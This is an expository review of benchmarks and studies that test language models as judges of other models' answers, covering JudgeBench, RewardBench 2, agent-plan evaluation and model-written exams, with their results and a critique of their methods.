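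Preference labels can support a claim about many cases, such as that visitors to Chatbot Arena tend to prefer one model to another. They are weak evidence that a judge got a particular case wrong, unless many people voted on that case and nearly all of them agreed. Removing close calls, as Baig and colleagues did, makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but the benchmark then doesn't test judges on those cases.

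### Popularity and correctness

The argument for using human agreement as the standard starts with differences between models that answer keys miss. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B had close scores on MMLU, 47.0 and 52.1, but people strongly preferred Vicuna's answers, and GPT-4 gave Vicuna 6.39 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 2.61 for LLaMA. Zheng and colleagues argue that human preference directly measures how useful a chatbot is, and it is hard to think of a better measure for a task like writing a travel blog post.

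One objection to testing a judge by its agreement with people is that people may reward an answer for sounding good, and a judge that agrees with them will do the same. Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues illustrates this. They trained a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, on only 3,000 conversations with GPT-4. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3, but GPT-4's mark for it on MT-Bench rose from 2.74 to 5.95. Training on about 77 times as much text raised the MMLU score to 47.1 but the MT-Bench mark only to 6.00. They conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4, and probably people, prefer.

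Some of that jump was a real improvement, because a model that answers the question is more useful than one that rambles. But the marks barely reflected the large gain in knowledge that followed. Arena later found a similar pattern among much stronger models, with votes nearly unrelated to factual accuracy.

A judge may not need to understand the answers to predict the votes. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, a weak model that won only 18% of its own mathematics comparisons on MT-Bench, on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes to output only a verdict. After training, it agreed with voters 85.5% of the time when ties were excluded, close to GPT-4's 87%. The gap was wider with ties included, at 56.8% against 64%. Many of the voters' questions were probably easy enough for Vicuna to judge on their merits. But a model that could rarely solve a hard problem still came close to GPT-4, so high agreement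 with voters does not guarantee that a judge will notice a wrong answer.

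## Judges tested on answers known to be right or wrong

Researchers can test directly whether a judge notices wrong answers only if they know which answer in each pair is right. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from such pairs because they doubted that voters could reliably label answers to hard questions.

One of their questions asks for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. The total output power may not exceed 2, and the noise has a power of 1. One answer treats the 2 as the signal power alone and gets 0.79 bits. The other first subtracts the noise, which leaves 1 for the signal, and gets the correct 0.5 bits. Both answers use the standard formula and read equally well, so a voter who had never studied information theory would have little besides length and confidence to judge them by.

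Preference labels also no longer distinguished between strong judges. With the same prompt and scoring rule, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 79% and 80% on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, they scored 52%, 57% and 64% respectively.

### Which standard comes first

A correctness label can determine which of two answers is better only if correctness matters more than the other qualities people want. Tan and colleagues rank correctness below following the instruction and above style.

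One objection is that no single order of criteria suits every task. Suppose a parent asks for the dose of a medicine in one sentence. One answer gives the right dose in two sentences, and the other a wrong dose in one. A judge who puts instructions first would choose the wrong dose. Tan and colleagues could reply that they only require an answer to attempt the question, as "Barcelona" does when someone asks for the capital of Spain, but then it is unclear where explicit constraints such as length belong in the order.

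Other researchers have ordered the criteria differently. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, told judges to consider correctness first, then instructions, then helpfulness. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, argue that the criteria often depend on the user's priorities. This objection matters little for JudgeBench itself, where both answers normally attempt the question and only one is right. It matters more if someone adopts its order as a general rule for marking.

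### How Tan and colleagues made the pairs

Tan and colleagues took knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench, all with known answers or test programs. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and marked the answers automatically. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for the rest. This produced 350 pairs: 154 in knowledge, 98 in reasoning, 56 in mathematics and 42 in coding.

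The selection was based on the premise that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The benchmark's difficulty therefore depends on GPT-4o's ability in 2024, and the test is much easier for a judge that can reliably solve the questions.

The automatic marking sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers as well and discarded those on which the two methods disagreed, so no label depended on GPT-4o-mini alone.

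### Why one model wrote both answers

Tan and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model, which makes them similar in style. With answers from different models, a judge might have picked the right one by recognising the stronger model's style, or favoured answers it had written itself. Using a single model also seems to have kept length from indicating which answer was right. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in pairs whose answers differed noticeably in length, the right answer was the longer one half the time.

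This method is biased against the source model, which has to judge questions selected because they were hard for it. To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | 36.7% |
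| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 32.2% |

The three judges that hadn't written the answers in either set scored about 4 points lower on Claude's answers, so the new pairs were somewhat harder in general. Some of that drop may come from the mix of subjects, since knowledge questions made up 57% of the new set and 44% of the old one. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped almost 20 points, and the order of the top two judges reversed. So neither set can show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o was the better judge.

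### How the scoring rule treats guessing

Because JudgeBench counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, a simple formula gives the score of any judge that never declares a tie:

score = average accuracy of single verdicts − half the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts

The formula works because a judge that picks a different answer in each order is right once, so each such pair adds half a point to its average accuracy but nothing to its score.

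A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can therefore score 25% by choosing at random each time, or 0 by always picking the answer shown first. If it instead picks whichever answer comes first alphabetically, it chooses the same answer in both orders and scores about 50%.

Tan and colleagues compare all their judges with a guessing rate of 50%, and describe GPT-4o as hardly better than chance. This comparison is too harsh on judges whose verdicts depend on the order of the answers. Skywork's 70B judge, for instance, scored 57% but contradicted itself on 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped, so about 67% of its individual verdicts were right.

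The rule also complicates comparisons with reward models, which developers use mainly to train other models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order cannot affect it. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally did better than judges. But when only a single verdict is counted, the best reward model's accuracy stays at 64%, slightly below the 67% of Skywork's judge.

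### The first results

The table shows a selection of the original results. They are now history, since all of these models have much stronger successors.

| Judge | Type | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | Reasoning model | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning model | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
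| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Skywork 70B | Model trained to judge | 55.8 | 55.1 | 73.2 | 47.6 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| ChatEval | Two GPT-4o agents in discussion | 32.5 | 31.6 | 44.6 | 31.0 | 34.0 |
| PandaLM | Model trained to judge | 9.1 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 16.7 | 13.1 |

The general and reasoning models in the table first wrote their own answer, then compared the two given answers with it. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict, its score fell from 56.6% to 50.9%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, did much better than the others. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 71% at its lowest effort setting and 81% at its highest.

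Specialised judges mostly did badly, sometimes for reasons other than misjudging the answers. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts, although no pair was a tie. It could also read only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers.

### JudgeBench in 2026

By September 2026 the best judges could pick the correct answer in more than 90% of the benchmark's pairs. Li and colleagues tested 17 judges on the 350 pairs, showing each pair in one randomly chosen order, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 93.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 90.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88.9%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.4% and GPT-4.1 71.7%. PairRM, an older reward model, came last with 54.3%.

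In November, Subramanian showed the pairs in both orders but averaged each judge's stated probabilities instead of counting contradictions as errors. The last column below estimates the score under the original rule, assuming that averaging produced the right answer for half of the contradictions.

| Judge | Score | Verdicts that changed with the order | Estimated original score |
|---|---|---|---|
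| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 2.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 1.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 84.4% | 9.7% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning | 70.1% | 29.3% | 55% |

JudgeBench therefore still separates weak judges from strong ones, and fast verdicts from considered ones, but it can no longer tell the best judges apart. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning differ by about six pairs, and a different random selection of 350 questions could move either score by nearly three points. The questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so newer judges may have been trained on them. Tan and colleagues suspected the same problem in the mathematics and code pairs of the original RewardBench, where the best model had reached 97%.

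Reasoning helped even a very small model, raising the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B from 66% to 84%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But with reasoning, Qwen took a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop.

Subramanian also tested 14 "decision models", which return probabilities for a set of options without writing any text. On their own, they scored between 67% and 85%. When GPT-5.6 first wrote a short reference answer for each question, 11 of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%. With a good reference, a judge only has to check whether two final answers match.

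The remaining gaps between judges seem to be real rather than due to bad labels. Li and colleagues had a team member recheck the pairs that GPT-6 or JEV, a cheap decision model, had got wrong. The checker did not see the labels or the judges' verdicts. The two judges had disagreed on 69 of these pairs. The checker sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one, and could not decide on the other 11.

HaluEval, a collection of answers labelled as either supported by a given text or made up, did much worse on the same check. Of the 26 rechecked answers that both judges had apparently misjudged, 24 had labels that the text did not support. The accuracy of such labels depends on how they were made, and strong judges can expose errors in them.

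Tan and colleagues' method works with any source model, so it could produce a tougher version of JudgeBench. The four best decision models scored 74% to 78% on the pairs made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, compared with 81% to 85% on the original pairs. A stronger source model would probably make the pairs harder still, but it would also get fewer of the available questions wrong.

### Answers based on a supplied text

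In JudgeBench, the judge needs its own knowledge and reasoning. But many companies use models to answer questions from documents or to summarise them, and the judge then has to check the answer or summary against the text. Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench to test this skill. It has 2,000 pairs of answers in eight groups of about 250.

In one pair, the text is about the 2015 American basketball draft. One answer names the team that won the first pick and the player it chose. The other adds that the Los Angeles Lakers had the first pick in 2018, which the text does not mention, so the first answer is better.

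In the benchmark, a judge first considers whether refusing to answer was appropriate, then which answer is more faithful to the text, then which is more complete, and finally which is more concise. Some labels come from earlier human ratings of the answers. For others, Xu and colleagues had a model spoil a good answer, for example by adding unsupported claims, or write a refusal to a question that the text did answer, so they knew which answer was worse.

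Both verdicts must be right, so a judge that guessed at random would score 25%. The best of 20 judges, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.9%. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current judges, but the pattern of errors is still informative. o1 correctly preferred the real answer to a refusal in 96% of pairs when the text contained the answer, but correctly preferred the refusal in only 48% when it did not.

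On conciseness in question answering, o1 scored 15%, worse than chance. The better answers in this group averaged 116 tokens and the worse ones 281, so o1 probably favoured longer answers. OffsetBias, a much smaller model trained to resist such biases, scored highest, at 46%. The labels are more debatable here, though, because Xu and colleagues lengthened some answers by inserting quotations from the text, and a reader who wanted evidence might reasonably prefer those versions.

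Judges sometimes reached the right verdict without finding the flaw. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and decide whether each correct verdict rested on the right criterion. When only the verdicts that passed this check were counted, scores fell by about 20 points on average. The problem was worst for completeness and conciseness, where a judge can easily prefer the right answer for an unrelated reason. GPT-4o itself scored only 46% on the benchmark, so its reading of the explanations is a rough guide.

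### One right answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark designed for reward models, but it also works for judges. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the judge must find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The table shows where the labels come from and the scores of the best reward model in 2025 (Skywork-Reward-V2 8B) and the best general model (Gemini 2.5 Pro).

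| Domain | Prompts | Source of the label | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two models agree on whether an answer is accurate | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a check by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, then a check by hand | 96.7 | 88.1 |
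| Focus | 495 | A model writes the bad answers to a slightly altered request | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Written and checked by hand, with help from models | 81.2 | 81.1 |

Some labels are more reliable than others. A program can check whether a text contains the letter "u", but the factuality labels depend on two models, and people only spot-checked them. A judge would gain points for sharing those models' factual errors and lose points for avoiding them. Factuality is one of the largest of the six domains, although the overall score weights them equally.

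Skywork averaged 84.1% to Gemini's 79.5%, mainly because it led in factuality, safety and focus. But Gemini was 12 points better in mathematics, so the overall ranking would mislead someone choosing a judge for that subject.

In Subramanian's test on 300 of the prompts, Opus 5.5 scored 88.5%, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 87.8%, and Haiku 5.5 76.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 averages, since Subramanian seems to have left out the Ties prompts. Reference answers helped much less here than on JudgeBench, and often lowered accuracy. One small decision model found the right answer to only 28% of the precise-instruction prompts with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. A reference shows only one acceptable answer, even when a prompt has many, as with an instruction to avoid the letter "u".

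### Agents and their tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a search function or a company's booking system. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell if an agent has planned the right sequence of tool calls. It contains 3,808 synthetic workflows in 15 business fields, and each workflow has 8 to 19 available tools and a stored solution. Every request has an easy, a medium and a hard version. The harder versions are vaguer but require the same solution.

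Five models, from SmolLM3 3B to GPT-5.4, planned the tool calls. A program compared each plan with the stored solution and gave it four marks between 0 and 1, for choosing the right tools, supplying the right kinds of input, putting the calls in order, and covering the whole request. Six judges then gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same four points, with and without seeing the solution. The benchmark measures how close their marks are to the program's. For example, if the program gives 0.8 and a judge gives 1, their agreement is 80%.

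Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges levelled off at 77% to 82%, whatever their size. Averaged over the five respondents, the judges' results do fall close together, between 77.9% and 79.7%. But the results varied with which model wrote the plans, averaging 71% for SmolLM3 3B's plans and 84% for Llama 3.3 70B's.

The prompt may explain much of this, because judges without a reference were told to give full marks by default. If a judge gave full marks to everything, its agreement with the program would equal the respondent's average mark, which could easily be 80% for a good respondent. So a judge could score 80% without being able to tell good plans from bad ones.

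Verma and colleagues tried a default of half marks instead. Agreement rose by 4 to 6 points for the two weakest respondents but by no more than 1 point for the others. They conclude that task difficulty limits agreement when respondents are capable. That may be true, but reporting how many faulty plans each judge caught would test this more directly.

Seeing the solution helped some judges and hurt others. On average, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement by 3.9 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5. Verma and colleagues think these judges followed the solution too literally and rejected plans that would have worked equally well. They also gave Gemini a solution from an unrelated workflow, and its agreement on medium and hard requests was the same as with the correct solution. They regard this as proof that Gemini followed solutions too literally, but it fits at least as well with Gemini marking more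 harshly whenever any solution is present, because a judge that compared plans closely with an unrelated solution should have rejected almost all of them.

The program's marks are imperfect. A human annotator checked 120 hard cases and agreed with 92.7% of the program's marks overall, but with only 82.5% of its marks for inputs, because the program penalised harmless extra information. The mark for order is also crude because it compares the two lists position by position, so one unnecessary call at the start can put every later call in the wrong place.

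A plan is also easier to check than its consequences. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an agent's success can depend on the state of outside systems, which a judge cannot inspect if it receives only fixed text. Newer evaluators can run their own checks before giving a verdict.

Subramanian's results suggest that unintended side effects are much harder for judges to detect than an agent's success or failure. Experts had labelled 292 recorded runs of agents using websites. The four general-purpose judges would have rated a successful run above a failed one 87% to 93% of the time. For detecting side effects, their highest F1 score was 34%. F1 falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. Only 19 runs had side effects, so the 34% figure is imprecise.

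### What correctness labels leave out

JudgeBench has no tasks for which an answer key can't be written, such as judging the tone of a condolence letter. In the subjects it covers, it always pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so it doesn't test whether a judge can pick the clearer of two correct proofs or the more useful of two failed attempts at a program. It also labels whole answers by their results. If GPT-4o chose the right option in a multiple-choice question for a bad reason, a judge that rejected the answer because of its reasoning would be marked wrong.

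The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, such as a prompt asking for a colour of the rainbow. A judge does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. This tests whether a judge arbitrarily favours some right answers over others, but it still requires a list of the right answers.

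Long, free-form answers are hard to label even for factual accuracy. Li and colleagues tested JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 on 200 general answers that people had labelled as containing made-up claims or not. The three judges had no source text to check against, and their verdicts matched the labels 54% to 56% of the time, close to guessing, although their average stated confidence was above 90%. Some of the labels may be wrong, since they also come from HaluEval.

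Being better at spotting wrong answers doesn't seem to make a judge better at predicting which answers people find helpful. Subramanian had judges score 300 answers that people had rated for helpfulness. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are almost 25 points apart on JudgeBench, but the scores they gave these answers had nearly the same Spearman correlation with the human ratings, 0.44 and 0.43. Disagreement among the human raters may limit how high any judge's correlation can be, but six of the decision models had slightly higher correlations, up to 0.50, so the larger models may not have reached that limit.

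## Experiments on answering, question-writing and marking

Judge benchmarks take their labels from people, answer keys or test programs. Most model-written exams have no such labels, so trust in their marks rests on an argument about the examiner:

1. A model can restrict itself to questions that it can answer.
2. A model that can answer a question can also mark other answers to it.
3. Its marks on its own questions can therefore be trusted.

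Bai and colleagues based this argument on their pilot study, in which GPT-4 seemed to mark badly when it didn't know the answer. But the exam relies on a model marking well when it does know the answer, which the pilot study didn't test.

### Asking only answerable questions

There is good evidence that GPT-4 could keep to answerable questions, since experts accepted its answers to all 100 questions they checked. Other models have done worse at writing questions, even when they are good at answering them.

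In *MedEvalArena* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of the exams that American doctors take to qualify as specialists. The same six models judged as a panel whether each question was logically sound and medically accurate. Each model kept writing until the panel had passed 50 of its questions, and all six then took the combined 300-question exam. The last column of the table is calculated from the pass rates.

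| Family of the question writer | Questions the panel passed | Questions needed for 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | about 53 |
| Gemini | 92.3% | about 54 |
| Claude | 83.3% | about 60 |
| Kimi | 63.8% | about 78 |
| Grok | 56.0% | about 89 |
| DeepSeek | 46.0% | about 109 |

The six models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the exam, and the differences were not statistically significant. Models that answer medical questions about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how often they write sound questions.

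The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Prem and colleagues point out that their exam could reliably detect only differences of 9.2 points or more, so the models may not be equally good at answering. The exam also contained only questions that the panel had accepted. The panel would probably have rejected a question if several models disagreed with its answer key, which would have removed many of the questions on which the models' scores differed.

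The pass rates also depend on the judgment of models, including the model that wrote the question. The panel's verdicts were up to 11 points more favourable when judge and writer came from the same family, although none of these differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Five board-certified physicians answered 90 of the questions that had passed, and their answers matched the key 85.6% of the time on average. Physicians also make mistakes, so few of those keys can have been wrong. This check doesn't cover the rejected questions, some of which may have been good.

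A model may be able to answer its own question even if the question is faulty, for example because it has two correct options. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, tested more directly whether a model can tell that its own question and answer are sound. They asked eight models to write one question, with an answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The model that wrote the question criticised and revised its own work until it found nothing wrong. Other models then looked for errors, and a panel of models ruled on each alleged error, with people deciding when the panel was split. If a question failed, the model could try again, up to five attempts in total.

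The four weaker models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Llama 4 Maverick. Of their 176 final results, only one failed the author's own check, but 80 failed because another model found a fault. GPT-3.5 ended up with valid questions in 8 of the 44 areas. The four stronger models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale) produced a valid question every time.

Telling a weak model to ask only answerable questions therefore helps little, because the model can't detect when it has failed to do so. Strong models seem to do much better. But in this study, a question counted as valid if no other model found a fault that the adjudicators upheld, so mistakes too subtle for all the other models would have gone unnoticed.

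### Setting questions that are hard as well as sound

An exam that every respondent passes is of little use, even if its questions are sound. A good examiner also has to judge what other models will find difficult, and the best solver may not be the best at this. In Guo and colleagues' programming exam, the model that came seventh set the hardest questions. Two unrelated projects, both called BenchBench, have since studied how a model's ability to answer questions relates to its ability to set them.

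The smaller one is a blog experiment from May 2026, Strange Loop Canon's *Introducing BenchBench*. Each model read a report on existing benchmarks and then had to invent a solvable one that leading models would fail. Models that didn't succeed saw their failures and tried again. Only GPT-5.2 succeeded. Its benchmark consists of bundles of travel expenses, including duplicates and voided receipts, and the solver must give the total to be reimbursed in cents.

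GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the other models' benchmarks, but its own tasks often turned into simple checklists. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote elegant competition problems that were too easy. Gemini 3.5 Flash was better than Opus at creating benchmarks but worse at solving them. The post gives no scores, so we can't tell how large these differences were, and with only a handful of models compared, luck may have helped decide which came first.

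Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *BenchBench*. They summarised the topics of four existing benchmarks, which covered computer science, mathematics, medicine and understanding other people's thoughts. Models then wrote new questions from the summaries. Some versions were in Chinese or involved images. The models produced 16,669 questions, and automatic checks removed about 11% because they were ambiguous, had the wrong answer key or were otherwise unusable. Ten models answered most of the question sets.

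The table shows the share of each writer's questions that the checks removed, and the average discrimination of the rest. Discrimination is the correlation between getting a question right and doing well on the other questions. A value near zero means the question doesn't help separate strong respondents from weak ones.

| Question writer | Questions removed | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
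| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Across models that both wrote and answered questions, the Spearman correlation between the two abilities was about 0.37. Zheng, Luo and colleagues conclude that writing benchmarks is a distinct skill. It may be, but only six models had both roles throughout the study, too few for this correlation to rule out either no relationship or a strong one.

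They also report that writers with more unusable questions had lower discrimination, with a Pearson correlation of −0.62. The correlation depends almost entirely on GPT-5 mini, which was best on both measures. Among the other five writers, it is only about −0.15.

Their warning that a question can be hard for the wrong reason still applies. In one of the Chinese sets, leading models scored 62 points lower on Qwen3-Next's trick questions than on its ordinary ones. The paper presents this as effective design, but some of the trick questions may have been faulty ones that the checks missed, since Qwen3-Next also had the most questions removed and the lowest discrimination.

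Marro and colleagues' results show that models that are all strong solvers can write questions of very different difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 successfully answered 89% of GPT-5.2's valid questions, and GPT-5.2 answered all of Claude's. But Llama 4 Maverick succeeded on 59% of Claude's questions and only 9% of GPT-5.2's. Some of this gap could come from the marking. The model that wrote each question also decided whether to accept the answer, so a model that overlooked mistakes would seem to have written easier questions.

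### GPT-4 misled by the answers it was marking

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 made mistakes when marking basic mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. This is evidence against the claim that a model can mark whatever it can answer.

The test used the ten mathematics questions in MT-Bench. One of them gives the function *f*(*x*) = 4*x*³ − 9*x* − 14 and asks for *f*(2), which is 0. GPT-4 compared LLaMA-13B's answer with Vicuna-13B's on each question, in both orders, which produced 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

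| What GPT-4 did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Compared the two answers directly | 14 of 20 |
| Solved the problem first, with the two answers in view | 6 of 20 |
| Compared the answers with a solution it had written earlier, without seeing them | 3 of 20 |

In the last version, GPT-4 wrote the solution itself, without help from a person or a stronger model, so the improvement can't be due to new knowledge. The most likely explanation is that the answers it was shown had been misleading it. When GPT-4 solved the problem with those answers in view, it often made the same mistake as one of them.

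Twenty verdicts on ten questions are enough to show that writing the solution in advance worked better than comparing the answers directly, but the difference between six failures and three could easily be chance. The two respondents were also weak at mathematics, so GPT-4 received wrong answers more often than a judge of current models would.

LMExamQA's marking prompt is closest to the direct comparison because GPT-4 marked without a reference answer. The human annotators who checked its marks did have one.

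The answer a model would give to a question may not affect how it marks other models' answers unless it writes that answer down. The exam's question on cosmetic surgery is an example. GPT-4's own answer, printed in the paper, includes liposuction, but GPT-4 deducted marks from Flan-UL2 for omitting it only when it had to explain its marks in writing.

The two studies differ in ways that limit the comparison. LMExamQA contains few calculations, and GPT-4 scored its answers one at a time, so no second answer could influence the score. Explanations of pest control or health policy may also be less likely to mislead a judge than a plausible line of algebra. But the exam's results don't show how often a respondent's error misled GPT-4, because Bai and colleagues didn't compare its marks with and without a reference answer.

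Current models usually reason before giving a verdict, and JudgeBench suggests that this helps a great deal. However, a judge that can see the answers while it reasons can still copy a mistake from them.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model judges answers to questions it can't answer correctly itself. They collected human correctness labels for 1,200 model answers to questions from MT-Bench and from BFF-Bench, their own set of business and finance questions. Some BFF-Bench questions call for an explanation, such as how a provision differs from a contingent liability, and others for a calculation, such as the yield on two bonds.

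Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the human labels only on questions they could answer correctly themselves. This alone doesn't prove that lack of knowledge caused the inaccurate marks, because questions that a judge answers incorrectly tend to be harder overall, and wrong answers to hard questions may contain subtler errors.

The experiments with references address this objection because they change the information the judge has while keeping the questions the same. Human-written references largely closed the gap. Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people better when it had human-written references than GPT-4o did with model-written ones. This suggests that better references can improve a judge's agreement with people more than a stronger model can.

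This result supports part of the argument for model-written exams. If an examiner asks only questions it can answer, it avoids the cases in which judges did worst. The result also shows the risk if the examiner misjudges which questions it can answer, because any reference it writes will then contain its mistake.

The human labels are also open to doubt. Several people labelled each answer in the published data and could choose "Not sure". All three labels for one of GPT-4o's answers about an American tax return are "Incorrect", but an answer in a conversation about the risk of a two-stock portfolio has one "Incorrect" label and two "Not sure" labels.

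Law provides weaker evidence in the same direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave three models the knowledge test for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They scored 70 to 74 points, while the examining committee expected more than 90%. When another model graded the models' work, its grades differed substantially from the committee's. Gaps in legal knowledge may explain the disagreement, but so may different standards for good legal writing.

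### Marking with the source text supplied

A judge's knowledge should matter much less when the text it is given contains everything it needs. *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, June 2026) tested this with two models and four sets of reading questions. Each model read a passage, answered a question about it, and then judged whether its own answer was correct, with the passage still available.

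On three of the four sets, the models answered more accurately than they judged. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require the reader to connect several facts.

If both scores are simple accuracy over the same answers, a model that scores lower at judging its answers than at answering would have judged better by approving everything. For example, a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly would get 80 of 100 verdicts right by marking every answer correct.

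The same arithmetic makes the comparison an odd test of whether judging is easier than answering. The more accurate a model's answers are, the higher its judging score must be to match that accuracy. MuSiQue may be the exception partly because it is difficult. When a model gets more answers wrong, approving everything earns a lower score, which a judge can beat by a wider margin. A fairer test would use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as JudgeBench does.

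Bandyopadhyay also examined the models' attention, which is how much weight a model gives each part of the text when processing it. The models gave the passage three to five times less attention when judging than when answering, and they gave the answer they were judging hardly any. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, but this pattern would explain verdicts based on a general impression.

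Further training on answering also made the models too willing to accept answers, while further training on judging made them worse at answering. The study covers only two models, both marking their own work, so it can't show how well they would mark someone else's answers. A model that misread the passage when answering may well misread it the same way when marking.

Judging can also be much easier than answering if someone else has already found the possible mistake. Checking whether one line of a proof follows from the line before takes far less skill than writing the proof. In Marro and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 gave no successful answers to the questions set by the four strongest models. But on 61 alleged errors that had gone to human adjudicators, it agreed with the adjudicators 93% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.2 did.

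GPT-3.5 had a lot of help, however. The adjudicators could read a debate between the model that alleged the error and the model that wrote the answer, and the second model could admit its mistake. When it did, GPT-3.5 only had to notice the admission. The method also depends on a model finding the error first. The question-writers accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers, and an accepted answer counted as correct without further checks.

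### What a reference answer repairs

A reference can only help if the judge uses it. To test whether judges do, *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave them deliberately false references. Each question had two answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. The judge had to say whether each answer agreed with the reference provided, so guessing would score 50%.

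The table shows the results for SciQ, a set of science questions. A random replacement was an answer of the same type taken from another question, such as a different person's name. A plausible replacement was a believable wrong answer.

| Judge | True reference | Random replacement | True reference | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
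| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

These judges were right more than 90% of the time when the references were true, but several did no better than guessing when the references were absurd, often because they rejected an answer that plainly matched the reference. GPT-5 almost always followed the reference, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

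Instructions in the prompt helped only a little. Stronger instructions to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on SciQ's random replacements from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66. On plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss slightly. Qwen3's reasoning version, which is trained to reason before answering, did far better than the ordinary version on both random and plausible replacements.

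A judge is sometimes right to ignore a false reference, since most users would want it to notice a mistake in the answer key. But a judge can't always tell a mistaken key from one that is newer than its training data. If a company has changed its refund policy, for example, a judge that relies on its training data will mark the correct answer wrong. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed false references more readily for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change, so this error may be less of a danger than the SciQ figures suggest.

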